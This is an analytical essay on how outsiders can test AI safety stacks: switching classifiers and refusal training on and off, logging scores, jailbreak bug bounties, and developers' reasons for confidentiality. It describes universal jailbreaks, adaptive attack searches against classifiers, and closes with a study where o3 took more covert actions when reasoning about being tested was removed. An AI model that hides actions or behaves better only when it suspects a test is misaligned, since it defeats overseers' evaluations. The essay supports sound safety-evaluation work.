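Verdict logging is enough here, provided the log also keeps the scores behind the verdicts. Researchers need the scores to compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate. Karne looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest wording but answered in a softer one. The best single monitor let 153 of them through and the best pair let through 108, but the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. When Karne adjusted the best single monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 1.8%, it let through 116, so most of the pair's advantage came from accepting more false alarms.

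A log of yes-or-no verdicts would have shown the extra false alarms, but not what one monitor would do at a looser threshold. With scores, a tester can recalculate the results for any threshold without rerunning the prompts.

The log also has to include the model's answer to each request, because otherwise the tester can't tell which requests a monitor needed to catch and which the model would have refused. In tests of AI agents, the agent must not be able to see the recording. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends "silent monitoring", in which records flow one way to the human evaluators, because a capable agent may behave differently if it notices it is being observed.

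#### Safeguards that alter the answer

Each safeguard that changes the answer, including the system prompt, needs its own switch. Some of these switches probably exist already. OpenAI could presumably turn on Astra's stricter refusal boundary for a tester's account without changing anything else.

Charnock and colleagues' AL1 lets testers switch classifiers on and off, but not system prompts or stricter boundaries. Testers should also record the order of the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system, and warn that results don't transfer between orders. Lu would let testers relax selected safeguards only inside a sealed test environment whose outer barriers stay in place, so this kind of study could be done only where such an environment exists.

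#### Training methods

To study training methods, a tester needs versions of the model that differ only in which of those methods the developer used. Two methods require four versions, one for each combination of using or omitting them.

Charnock and colleagues' AL1 includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. If a developer applies method A and then method B, the checkpoints provide three of the four versions: the model with neither method, with A alone and with both. The version with B alone never existed, so someone has to train it. That may be affordable for a late stage such as refusal training, but data filtering happens at the start, so each new version has to be trained from scratch. Developers would probably do this only with small models, and the results might not hold for a flagship model.

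Tlaie and Farrell list an easier option, comparing a model's safety before and after extra training. A tester with permission to retrain the model can do this without the developer's help. The comparison shows how one added stage changed a finished model, but it leaves the same gap.

OpenAI tried to "decorrelate" refusal training from its biology classifiers by keeping the two kinds of training separate. A tester can check whether the model and the classifiers now fail on different requests by logging the classifiers' scores and letting the model answer every prompt. To find out whether the separate training was the reason, the tester also needs OpenAI to train another version of the model or the classifiers without that separation.

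#### Account enforcement and human review

These safeguards respond to a user's history, so a list of separate prompts can't test them. A tester could run scripted accounts, some imitating a persistent attacker and others a legitimate security engineer, with enforcement switched on for a random half of each. The tester would measure how long each account lasts, how many harmful answers it gets before the developer acts, and how many legitimate accounts get banned. The human reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are part of the test.

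Enforcement can also depend on the other safeguards. If a developer bans accounts partly based on how many of their requests were blocked, switching off a classifier also removes evidence for a ban. The tester would need the enforcement logs to see this. Records of how reviewers reach their decisions would help too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access to governance records and staff interviews.

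*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that some measures of a safeguard's effectiveness need data from several platforms, for example to trace circulating material back to the model that produced it. A single company's logs also don't show what a banned user does next, so a ban that only sends the user to a competitor would look like a success.

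### Conditions for a valid study

Even a tester who has every switch in the table can get a meaningless result if the stack changes during the study. If Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 midway through a study, the drop in blocked requests would have looked like an effect of whichever arms the tester ran last. Testers can reduce this risk by running the arms in random order and by sending the same small set of prompts every day to check for drift.

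Some responses will differ between runs even when nobody has changed anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts through their safeguards a second time, with the model set to choose its most likely next word at every step, and 6.3% of the responses still differed. They trace this to how the software groups requests for processing, which alters rounding errors and can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. A tester needs repeated runs of an unchanged stack to know how much variation to expect.

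The system also has to treat the tester's account the same way throughout a study. Each test prompt should start a new conversation so that Anthropic's servers don't send it straight to the fallback model. An account that sends hundreds of harmful requests is also bound to look suspicious, so unless its risk setting is fixed, later arms of the study could test a stricter model than earlier ones.

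Account bans are a more obvious problem. McKenzie and colleagues report that their experiments on Claude Opus 4 would have got their account banned if Anthropic had not approved the work. Exempting testers from bans solves this but also turns off account enforcement, so the results apply only to the stack without that safeguard. To study enforcement, testers need accounts that the developer can ban and an agreement that the ban won't extend to their organisation.

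#### Whether the tested stack is the deployed one

Without Anthropic's disclosure, outsiders could not easily have discovered that its 2025 challenge used larger classifiers than the ones it deployed. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch when evaluators test a model before release, because the model may change substantially in the final weeks.

A developer can give the tester a record of the exact model, classifiers, thresholds and order of safeguards. The tester can then partly check this record by sending the same prompts through the test environment, with every safeguard switched on, and through an ordinary customer account. Comparing block decisions works better than comparing the wording of answers, which varies even when the configuration is the same. If the block decisions differ on one prompt in a hundred, a test of 300 prompts has about a 95% chance of finding at least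 one difference. It could still miss a difference that affects only rare requests.

The switches also need checking, which a tester can do by turning off a classifier and sending prompts it is known to block. Lu proposes an independent verifier, a person or program that confirms a control works as intended and repeats the check whenever the configuration changes.

These checks provide evidence but not proof. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies and are separate from AL1 to AL3. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. In an interaction study,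 changing the threshold of any safeguard could be enough to make a finding lapse.

#### Queries, transcripts and time

A study can need far more requests than an ordinary customer is allowed. At the earlier estimate of 1,900 prompts per arm, a four-arm study of two safeguards takes 7,600 requests, and a 29-arm study of seven safeguards takes about 55,000. Karne's design required 15,528 answers from Gemma (647 requests, each in three wordings, with eight answers per wording).

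Adaptive attacks need many more queries. For each harmful request, Alotaibi and Ahmed's search tried up to 720 candidate prompts, in 30 rounds of 24. They tested 100 requests against seven safeguards and an unprotected model, with three runs of each, so the total could reach 1.7 million candidates. They ran their own copies of public models, so they had no developer's rate limits or fees to deal with.

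Testers also need to keep the full text of the answers, including the harmful ones, and need a grader that will judge them. The language model that graded Alotaibi and Ahmed's results refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. A second grader classed 167 of the 240 as harmful. Counting the missing judgments as failed attacks would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard. Testers who use a commercial model as the grader risk the same problem because it has its own safeguards.

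All this is hard to fit into the time evaluators usually get. Outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, while the European code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. An interaction study involves both, and it has to repeat any adaptive attack against each combination of safeguards. With a large enough quota, the tester can test many combinations at once, but people still have to read the doubtful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person label 618 of them.

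Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't offer more time could partly compensate with fuller information or deeper access. For example, the probabilities behind each word let a tester reach a reliable estimate from fewer answers. Documents about the classifiers could help a tester choose which pairs to study first, but the tester would still have to run all four arms for each pair.

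## The case for testing only the finished product

Black-box testing requires far less help from a developer than an interaction study does, and there is a good argument that it measures what matters most. Customers and attackers both face the assembled stack, never an output classifier by itself. If the stack gives someone instructions for a weapon, the harm to victims is the same whichever safeguard should have stopped it.

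Testing the finished product also catches faults that appear only when the safeguards are combined, such as the extra false refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack. Many people can take part in this testing. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, argue that outsiders notice problems that a developer's staff miss because they know the design too well. They add that no single outside organisation, such as a government institute, has all the expertise needed.

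### What Cen and Alur claim

The most careful academic defence of black-box testing is Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which covers AI systems in general and uses a New York law on hiring software as its main example. It compares four things a developer could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the trained model and the system's "skeleton", which is the architecture, including how the components connect, without the trained weights.

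The data, the procedure and the skeleton are each compatible with many different models. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system that people will use. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which is the weakest way to examine that model.

A diagram of a safety stack would be part of the skeleton. Cen and Alur think the skeleton may be the easiest part of a system to interpret, and that it can expose a mismatch between a company's claims and its product. But a diagram can't show how often the stack fails.

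They also list practical advantages. Black-box tests reveal little besides outputs, so they protect trade secrets. Auditors can try situations that haven't yet occurred. The same test still works after a developer rebuilds the system, provided the kinds of input and output stay the same. This is useful when safeguards change as fast as OpenAI's. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, then concentrated on the model's own refusals for Astra. A tester could have sent the same list of prompts to both, whereas studying each safeguard would have required redesigning the experiment.

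Cen and Alur call black-box access "not always sufficient" and note that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the company followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the training pipeline, because a procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. So their paper supports black-box access as a minimum, and a developer who cited it to refuse anything more would be misreading it.

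They decide how much access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical test, which requires choosing whether to presume that the product complies. Suppose a rule allows a product to give harmful answers to at most 1% of an agreed population of prompts. A tester sends 100 randomly chosen prompts from that population and gets no harmful answers. Under a presumption of compliance, the product passes. Under a presumption of non-compliance, 100 clean results are too few, because a product that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce them about 37% of the time. The developer would need about 300 clean results to bring that figure down to 5%.

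The presumption also affects how much a company wants to help. A company that has to prove compliance has a reason to offer testers more queries, but it gains nothing by disclosing more if the auditor has to prove a violation. Either way, the question is about a rate, as it is under the New York law. Cen and Alur say it isn't clear that auditors need more than black-box access under that law once they know the mix of applicants. The comparison with safeguards is imperfect, because attackers choose prompts that they expect to get through rather than drawing them from an agreed population.

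Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" fits layered safeguards badly, though it is reasonable for software that scores every application in the same way. A tester whose prompts look like an attack may face Astra's stricter refusal boundary, as well as monitors that examine more context than they do for most customers. Cen and Alur themselves list this kind of mismatch between audited and deployed behaviour as a problem for future work.

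### Bug bounties for safeguards

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, use this kind of testing. Bounties for safeguards are mostly for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that draw out harmful answers to many different questions.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that obtains detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement get free use of an alias, a model name that leads to the model and classifiers currently live on the company's most advanced product. This avoids the mismatch between tested and deployed classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 challenge. But the alias presumably changes whenever the product does, so a tester couldn't repeat an earlier attack on the same version of the model and classifiers.

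In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made the temporary programme ongoing. It also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. The rules of the preceding round treated the safeguards as a single system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get all five questions answered "without prompting moderation", so an entrant presumably had to get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers with the same prompt.

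OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), it pays for problems such as text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the hijacking works at least half the time. Google's bounty also excluded jailbreaks when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers, and DeepSeek had no bounty.

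The 2025 challenge shows what a test of the finished product can find. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by the company that runs Anthropic's bounty, reports more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in rewards. Of the four winning teams, one passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker, who doesn't have to start again with each question, and the organisers could identify one from the prompts and answers alone.

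Smaller payout figures are harder to interpret. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted six rewarded reports in OpenAI's public safety programme, with an average recent payout of $250. The post favours the explanation that the systems are mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Even a complete list of rewards wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody counts unreported attempts.

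Rewards are also larger for ordinary security research. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws. That is more than three times the top biology reward.

The bounties also have not produced the comparisons over time that black-box testing makes possible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry. The GPT-5.5 round set five on biology alone and covered only the desktop version of Codex. If more people had won the second round, the cause could have been weaker safeguards or an easier contest.

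### Scoring a jailbreak by its results

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted an apparent way around its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* points out that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating a separate classifier. So the two sides may have agreed about what the model wrote but not about whether it mattered.

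Someone who favours black-box testing would settle this by asking what the attacker gained. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that does much the same. Its four scores measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. None of them depends on which safeguard failed. But reviewers can raise the final rating if no quick fix exists, and judging that requires some knowledge of the cause.

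Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others because the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

### Obstacles to ordinary testing

Testing through an ordinary account can still break a developer's rules. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that developers enforcing their terms of service could suspend researchers who tested the models, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

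Longpre and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* after reviewing seven companies. Stanford HAI's policy brief on that review, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), says that none offered comprehensive protection for independent testing. The companies' terms did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to American national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a commitment not to punish people who test in good faith. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the proposal to American policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

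Conventional security researchers already had some protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear that the policy covers someone who persuades a chatbot to write something dangerous, and a policy on prosecutions doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

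HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that authorises good-faith testing of AI systems and gives researchers legal protection. It applies only if the system's owner adopts it.

The larger change since those reviews is that Anthropic and OpenAI now run their jailbreak bounties continuously, so accepted applicants have standing permission to attack the biology safeguards. In return, they accept confidentiality terms. Anthropic's participants may say that they took part, but they need the company's consent to disclose any details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Researchers who want to measure false refusals, or to publish without seeking consent, get little from these programmes.

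Elsewhere, the rules have become stricter. In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum where more than 229,000 members discussed ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X was changing its terms to penalise jailbreaking. Such rules may deter conscientious academics more than criminals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build rival models, observing that it binds only those who care about complying.

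Unannounced changes can also ruin a test that nobody has forbidden. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers disclosed too little about their model versions, or about the extra components and filters around them, for researchers to reproduce results. Two years later, Fable 5 launched with its hidden limit on work towards rival models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Earlier that year, developers had complained that quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, made it worse. Anthropic also warns that Fable's cyber classifiers may change in response to feedback.

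A version number for the whole stack, with a dated notice of each change, would solve much of this and reveal almost nothing about how the classifiers work. A frozen copy for testers would be better but would cost the developer more to maintain.

### Who finds the faulty layer

Even with stable versions and legal protection, a black-box tester still couldn't tell a developer which layer to repair, or a customer what would happen if one failed. Cen and Alur concede part of this, writing that the audits they propose don't necessarily show a company how to correct a fault and that deeper access may be more informative.

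The usual reply is that diagnosing failures is the developer's job. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and a crash-test laboratory can fail a car without redesigning it. The developer has the logs and can turn individual safeguards on and off, and OpenAI appears to use both. It reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure its defences still cover them. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as an improvement in the model layer.

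This is a good answer about repairs, since a developer who receives a working jailbreak can trace its path through the stack far more easily than an outsider could. It is less convincing about what happens when a safeguard fails. Customers and governments would want to know in advance how much protection the other layers would provide if someone got around the refusal training, and a black-box score doesn't show this. Frequent retesting would reveal the damage soon after it happened, but until then they would have to rely on the developer's own account.

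## The developers' case for confidentiality

Customers and governments have to rely on a developer's own account of how its safeguards back each other up, because the developer decides who may test them from inside and what those testers may publish. These are separate decisions, though arguments for confidentiality often treat them as one. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can examine secret details without making them public, and a developer can publish a finding that no one else was allowed to check.

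The companies set out their position in two documents from 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* explains how the company works with outside assessors and quotes from their contracts. In August, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, published a report on third-party assessments. It describes what member firms do or are considering and does not set a binding standard.

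Neither document contains every reason attributed to developers. Researchers who want more outside testing have inferred some of the others. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a model's owner may want to hide and suggest why, without claiming that every owner thinks this way. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops that the British defence think tank RUSI organised with Google's support. The participants included AI developers, but the paper doesn't attribute particular worries to particular firms.

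| Reason for confidentiality | Who gives it | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Details of safeguards help attackers | Frontier Model Forum | Publication |
| Designs and data are trade secrets | OpenAI and the Forum, in general terms | Publication |
| Assessors carry knowledge between rivals | Inferred by Charnock and colleagues | Access |
| Unprotected models can do harm | OpenAI and the Forum, as a need for strict security | Access |
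| Testing takes staff and can delay releases | The Forum on cost and time, Charnock and colleagues on staff and delay | Access |
| Findings could bring lawsuits or embarrassment | Inferred by Bucknall and colleagues | Both |

### Help for attackers

Someone who knows a classifier's threshold or weak spots can plan an attack in advance instead of learning by trial and error while being monitored. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even in documents meant for reviewers, detailed information on safeguards "could enable exploitation".

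But a tester can measure what a safeguard contributes without learning how it works. For example, a developer could keep its output classifier on its own servers and give the tester a setting that turns it off for one account. The tester would see which answers now come through, but not the classifier's weights, training examples or threshold.

She does learn which layer matters most. In the second invented stack, where the classifier stops nothing, an attacker who saw the four rates would know to ignore it and work only on the refusal training. So the results are more sensitive than the switch. Hurel and colleagues rate different kinds of access by the threats they enable, and they rate evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure and medium for jailbreaks. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

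Hurel and colleagues' scheme is less clear about switching safeguards off. It groups "safety control modification" with rewriting the model's weights, which they consider the riskiest kind of access, but it places input and output filters at the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues, whose levels they borrow, treat turning classifiers off as black-box access. A developer could therefore refuse a request to turn off a filter by calling it safety control modification, even though the same request could be classed as lowest-level access. The danger Hurel and colleagues associate with modification is a lasting change that affects every user. A setting that covers one test account and expires with the study wouldn't cause that.

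### Trade secrets and shared assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's examples of sensitive intellectual property include training data and model weights, but not classifiers. Bucknall and colleagues explain that safeguards might count too, because better safeguards let a company sell a model more widely, so a rival who learned how they work would gain commercially. This is plausible, since a classifier that blocks far fewer requests without becoming easier to bypass, as Anthropic claims for Fable 5.2, makes a better product.

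Some kinds of access also reveal a model's design indirectly. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each word. But a tester doesn't need those probabilities to measure how safeguards interact.

OpenAI's contracts already allow for sharing trade secrets. In one excerpt that OpenAI published, the duty of confidentiality lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the recipient must protect for as long as they remain secret.

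Companies in other industries have long shared confidential information with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors and to penetration testers, who are paid to break into their systems. Before a merger, the parties may have a "clean team" study confidential data in an isolated "clean room". Members of the team stay out of decisions where what they learned would create a conflict of interest. A company can also divide an audit so that different auditors see different parts. A study of how safeguards interact is harder to divide because someone has to compare all its arms, but that person needs to see only the results.

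Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and in 2023 the full model, including the weights, leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Of Hurel and colleagues' examples, this leak comes closest to a warning. Under structured access, the researchers would not have held the weights.

Even an assessor who obeys every contract will remember what she saw at one company when she tests the next. If the first company's classifier missed a type of request, she will probably try that type at the second, which then learns something from its rival's failure. Companies have a similar worry about their auditors. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2021) found that competitors are less likely to share an audit partner, the accountant who leads an audit, when they think leaks between them would be costly. The study shows that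 companies act on this worry, though not that auditors leak information.

AI developers have less choice, since few organisations can do this work. They could ask an assessor to assign separate teams to rival companies' models. But Brundage and colleagues see some of this spread of knowledge as a benefit, because auditors who work with several developers can notice common problems and pass on safeguards that work. If a tester learned at one company that two popular safeguards fail on the same requests, telling other companies would make their customers safer. The company that paid for the study might still resent sharing the finding with its rivals.

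### Unprotected models in outside hands

A full study of how safeguards interact includes an arm with no safeguards, in which the model will answer harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a malicious evaluator uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. A careless evaluator could lose the transcripts, which would contain the model's answers to harmful requests.

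Neither company document treats this as a reason to refuse all access. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI let outside organisations specialising in biology and cybersecurity test versions with and without safeguards. It also invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors who receive such versions for adequate security guarantees.

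That practice considerably weakens the objection. A vetted tester who can be trusted with an unprotected model to measure its capabilities can also be trusted to use it as a baseline. The main difference is that a study with thousands of prompts per arm produces a lot more harmful text to guard. The developer could keep that text on its own servers and return only a grade for each answer. But the tester would then have to trust the developer's grader, and a grader with its own safeguards may refuse to judge the worst answers, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

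### Staff time and release dates

Secure access takes work to set up, and Charnock and colleagues suspect that the employees who know how to do it are few and busy. Longer tests also need more supervision and can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the assessors and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate every engagement from the beginning. A study of how the safeguards interact could also take place after launch, when it wouldn't delay the release, although customers would already be using the product.

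Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level would cost $1 million or more. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

As an alternative that takes fewer resources, OpenAI can have outsiders review a test that its own staff run. It did this for gpt-oss before releasing the model's weights. OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and judged that few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to do the same. Instead, assessors spent several weeks examining its methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI published which changes it adopted and why it rejected the others. It hopes to use the approach elsewhere when outsiders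 can't practically run a test themselves.

The developer's staff could run each arm of an interaction study while outsiders check the design, which would save time and reveal little confidential information. However, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in how the developer carried out the test. For example, outsiders who reviewed only the design would not see that a classifier had stayed on when it was supposed to be off.

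### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Bucknall and colleagues infer that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is a reason for secrecy, though neither company document mentions it. They suggest that hiding the training data helps a company defend itself against copyright claims, and that harmful output from an unprotected model could damage the company's reputation. They also see an incentive for companies to be vague about which version an evaluator is testing, since the version that scores best on safety may not sell best.

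Test results could also expose a developer to legal liability. If a study found that an advertised classifier added almost no protection, and someone later got past the refusal training and caused harm, the victims' lawyers would want to know when the company read the study. A developer might therefore prefer that nobody run the study, so legal risk is a reason to refuse access as well as to oppose publication.

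Fear of an unfavorable finding explains developers' secrecy better than it justifies it, because customers need to know about unfavorable findings more than favorable ones. Brundage and colleagues write that audits can protect a company by giving it evidence that it took reasonable care, though this would help only a company that acted on what the auditors found.

Some legal limits are harder to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Privacy law should rarely affect a tester who sends her own prompts and records how the safeguards respond, but it would affect one who measures false refusals on real customers' traffic.

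### What developers offer instead

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum describe an arrangement in which the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how much access to give them. The Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". OpenAI by default gives them access to models that are public or ready for release, and gives more access "when the evaluations necessitate it". Assessors may use their own methods, but they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, and payment never depends on the results.

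METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that evaluate AI models, have all published reports that OpenAI reviewed first. OpenAI doesn't say how often it has asked for changes or withheld approval.

In one of the contract excerpts, OpenAI's confidential information includes any model version it hasn't released, that version's outputs, and whatever the tester discovers by using it. But another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the generally available version from confidentiality. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular contract may differ.

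Under these terms, an outsider who completed the four-arm study could publish the failure rate of the full product, which any customer could have measured. Results from the two arms that use a helpful-only model would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed otherwise, because it doesn't release that model. It's unclear from the excerpts whether the released model with its classifiers off counts as a public version, so the full product's failure rate might be the only result the outsider could publish without OpenAI's agreement.

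Less restrictive terms could still protect the details. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted or summarised report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. For a safety stack, the public version might state whether the remaining layers still blocked attacks as each layer was switched off in turn, without giving the attack success rates or the prompts that worked.

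The tests themselves can also be kept secret. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the US government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework whose details the White House did not plan to publish. AI safety advocates criticised this. The government would have access to the models, but the public could not judge whether the tests were any good.

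Testers need confidentiality too. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators have to hide their test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them, and that existing arrangements seldom protect this secrecy. Verdict logging makes the problem worse because it leaves a record of every prompt on the developer's servers. OpenAI agreed to keep no data from some evaluations of GPT-5. In a study that needs the logs, the developer could give them to the tester and delete its own copy.

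### Capability tests and safeguard tests

OpenAI grants its deepest access mainly for testing what a model can do, as when outside organisations tested GPT-5 without safeguards. It assigns the detailed testing of safeguards to red teaming, which it treats as separate from its three kinds of third-party assessment, and it doesn't set out what access red-teamers get. By 2026 OpenAI had gone somewhat further by letting Astra's red-teamers see which stage of the stack had blocked them.

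The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar division. Assessors who measure capabilities may need a version with limited safety training, while those who attack the safeguards may need a model with "representative safeguards in place", so that the test is realistic. Each version suits its purpose, but neither group can change one safeguard and measure again, because the first works with safeguards removed and the second with all of them running.

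The Forum does suggest that outsiders could examine whether a layered defence avoids single points of failure, but it makes this part of a "holistic review", in which assessors read the company's documents and check its reasoning. It acknowledges that such documents describe the intended design and show little about how a system performs under stress. A reviewer of the first invented stack could read that two safeguards protect every answer, find the argument sound, and never learn that most requests that get past the classifier also get past the refusal training.

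## The case for giving independent testers control of each safeguard

Suppose a developer says that its output classifier will catch whatever gets past the model's refusal training. A tester can check this directly by running a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, with the classifier on and counting the harmful answers that still get through. Advocates of deeper outside testing want someone who doesn't work for the developer to run this test and to control which safeguards are on or off.

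### Why an outsider, and why the switches

A developer's own staff could run the same experiment and publish the result. But an interaction study involves many judgement calls, and some, such as which scale to use and what counts as turning a safeguard "off", can change the result. A company could pick the more flattering figure every time without writing anything false.

Outsiders make judgement calls too, so it helps if they commit to them in advance. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute writes down its methods and scoring rules, and drafts the report, before it receives a model. The institute also argues that independent testers have fewer conflicts of interest, including over which risks to test. It doesn't claim they can certify a system as safe, because it considers the science too immature.

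From its early tests, the institute drew up a list of what evaluators need from a developer:

- a helpful-only version of the model, alongside the version that customers will get;
- the ability to turn safeguards off and on;
- permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples;
- regular technical discussions, covering the planned safeguards and the developer's own test results.

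AISI wanted these things to find out everything a model can do and whether the existing protections are sufficient. It didn't mention interactions between safeguards or say whether each one should have its own switch. Still, a tester with the first two items could fill in all four rows of the two-safeguard table.

Being able to turn safeguards on and off directly matters most when the tester is adapting an attack, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. If she has to ask the developer's staff for every new combination of safeguards, she will probably try fewer of them. She also has to take their word that the classifier was off.

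### What black-box audits miss

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits. They point out that scientists and engineers routinely study a system's components separately to trace a fault to its source. They also warn that a developer who knows what the auditors will ask can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

Tests of a safety stack could mislead even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose testers report 50 prompts that get harmful answers, and the developer retrains its classifier to block them. The next black-box test will show an improvement, but a tester who could turn the classifier off would find that the model itself is as likely to give harmful answers as before.

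The paper is mostly about the inside of the model and covers input and output filters only briefly. It supports the principle of studying safeguards separately, but has no data on how much testers learn by doing so.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to prevent leaks. Auditors could work remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they could work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Auditors could also get full access to a mock model and use it to design tests that the developer runs on the real one. A mock safety stack would let testers debug a 128-arm experiment in advance, though an attack adapted to the mock might fail on the real product. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may even be a smaller leak risk than employees, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

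### Models that recognise tests

A newer argument, made in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), is that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better when they think they are being tested. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited its chain of thought, which ordinary customers can't do. The rate of covert actions, which the model conceals, rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

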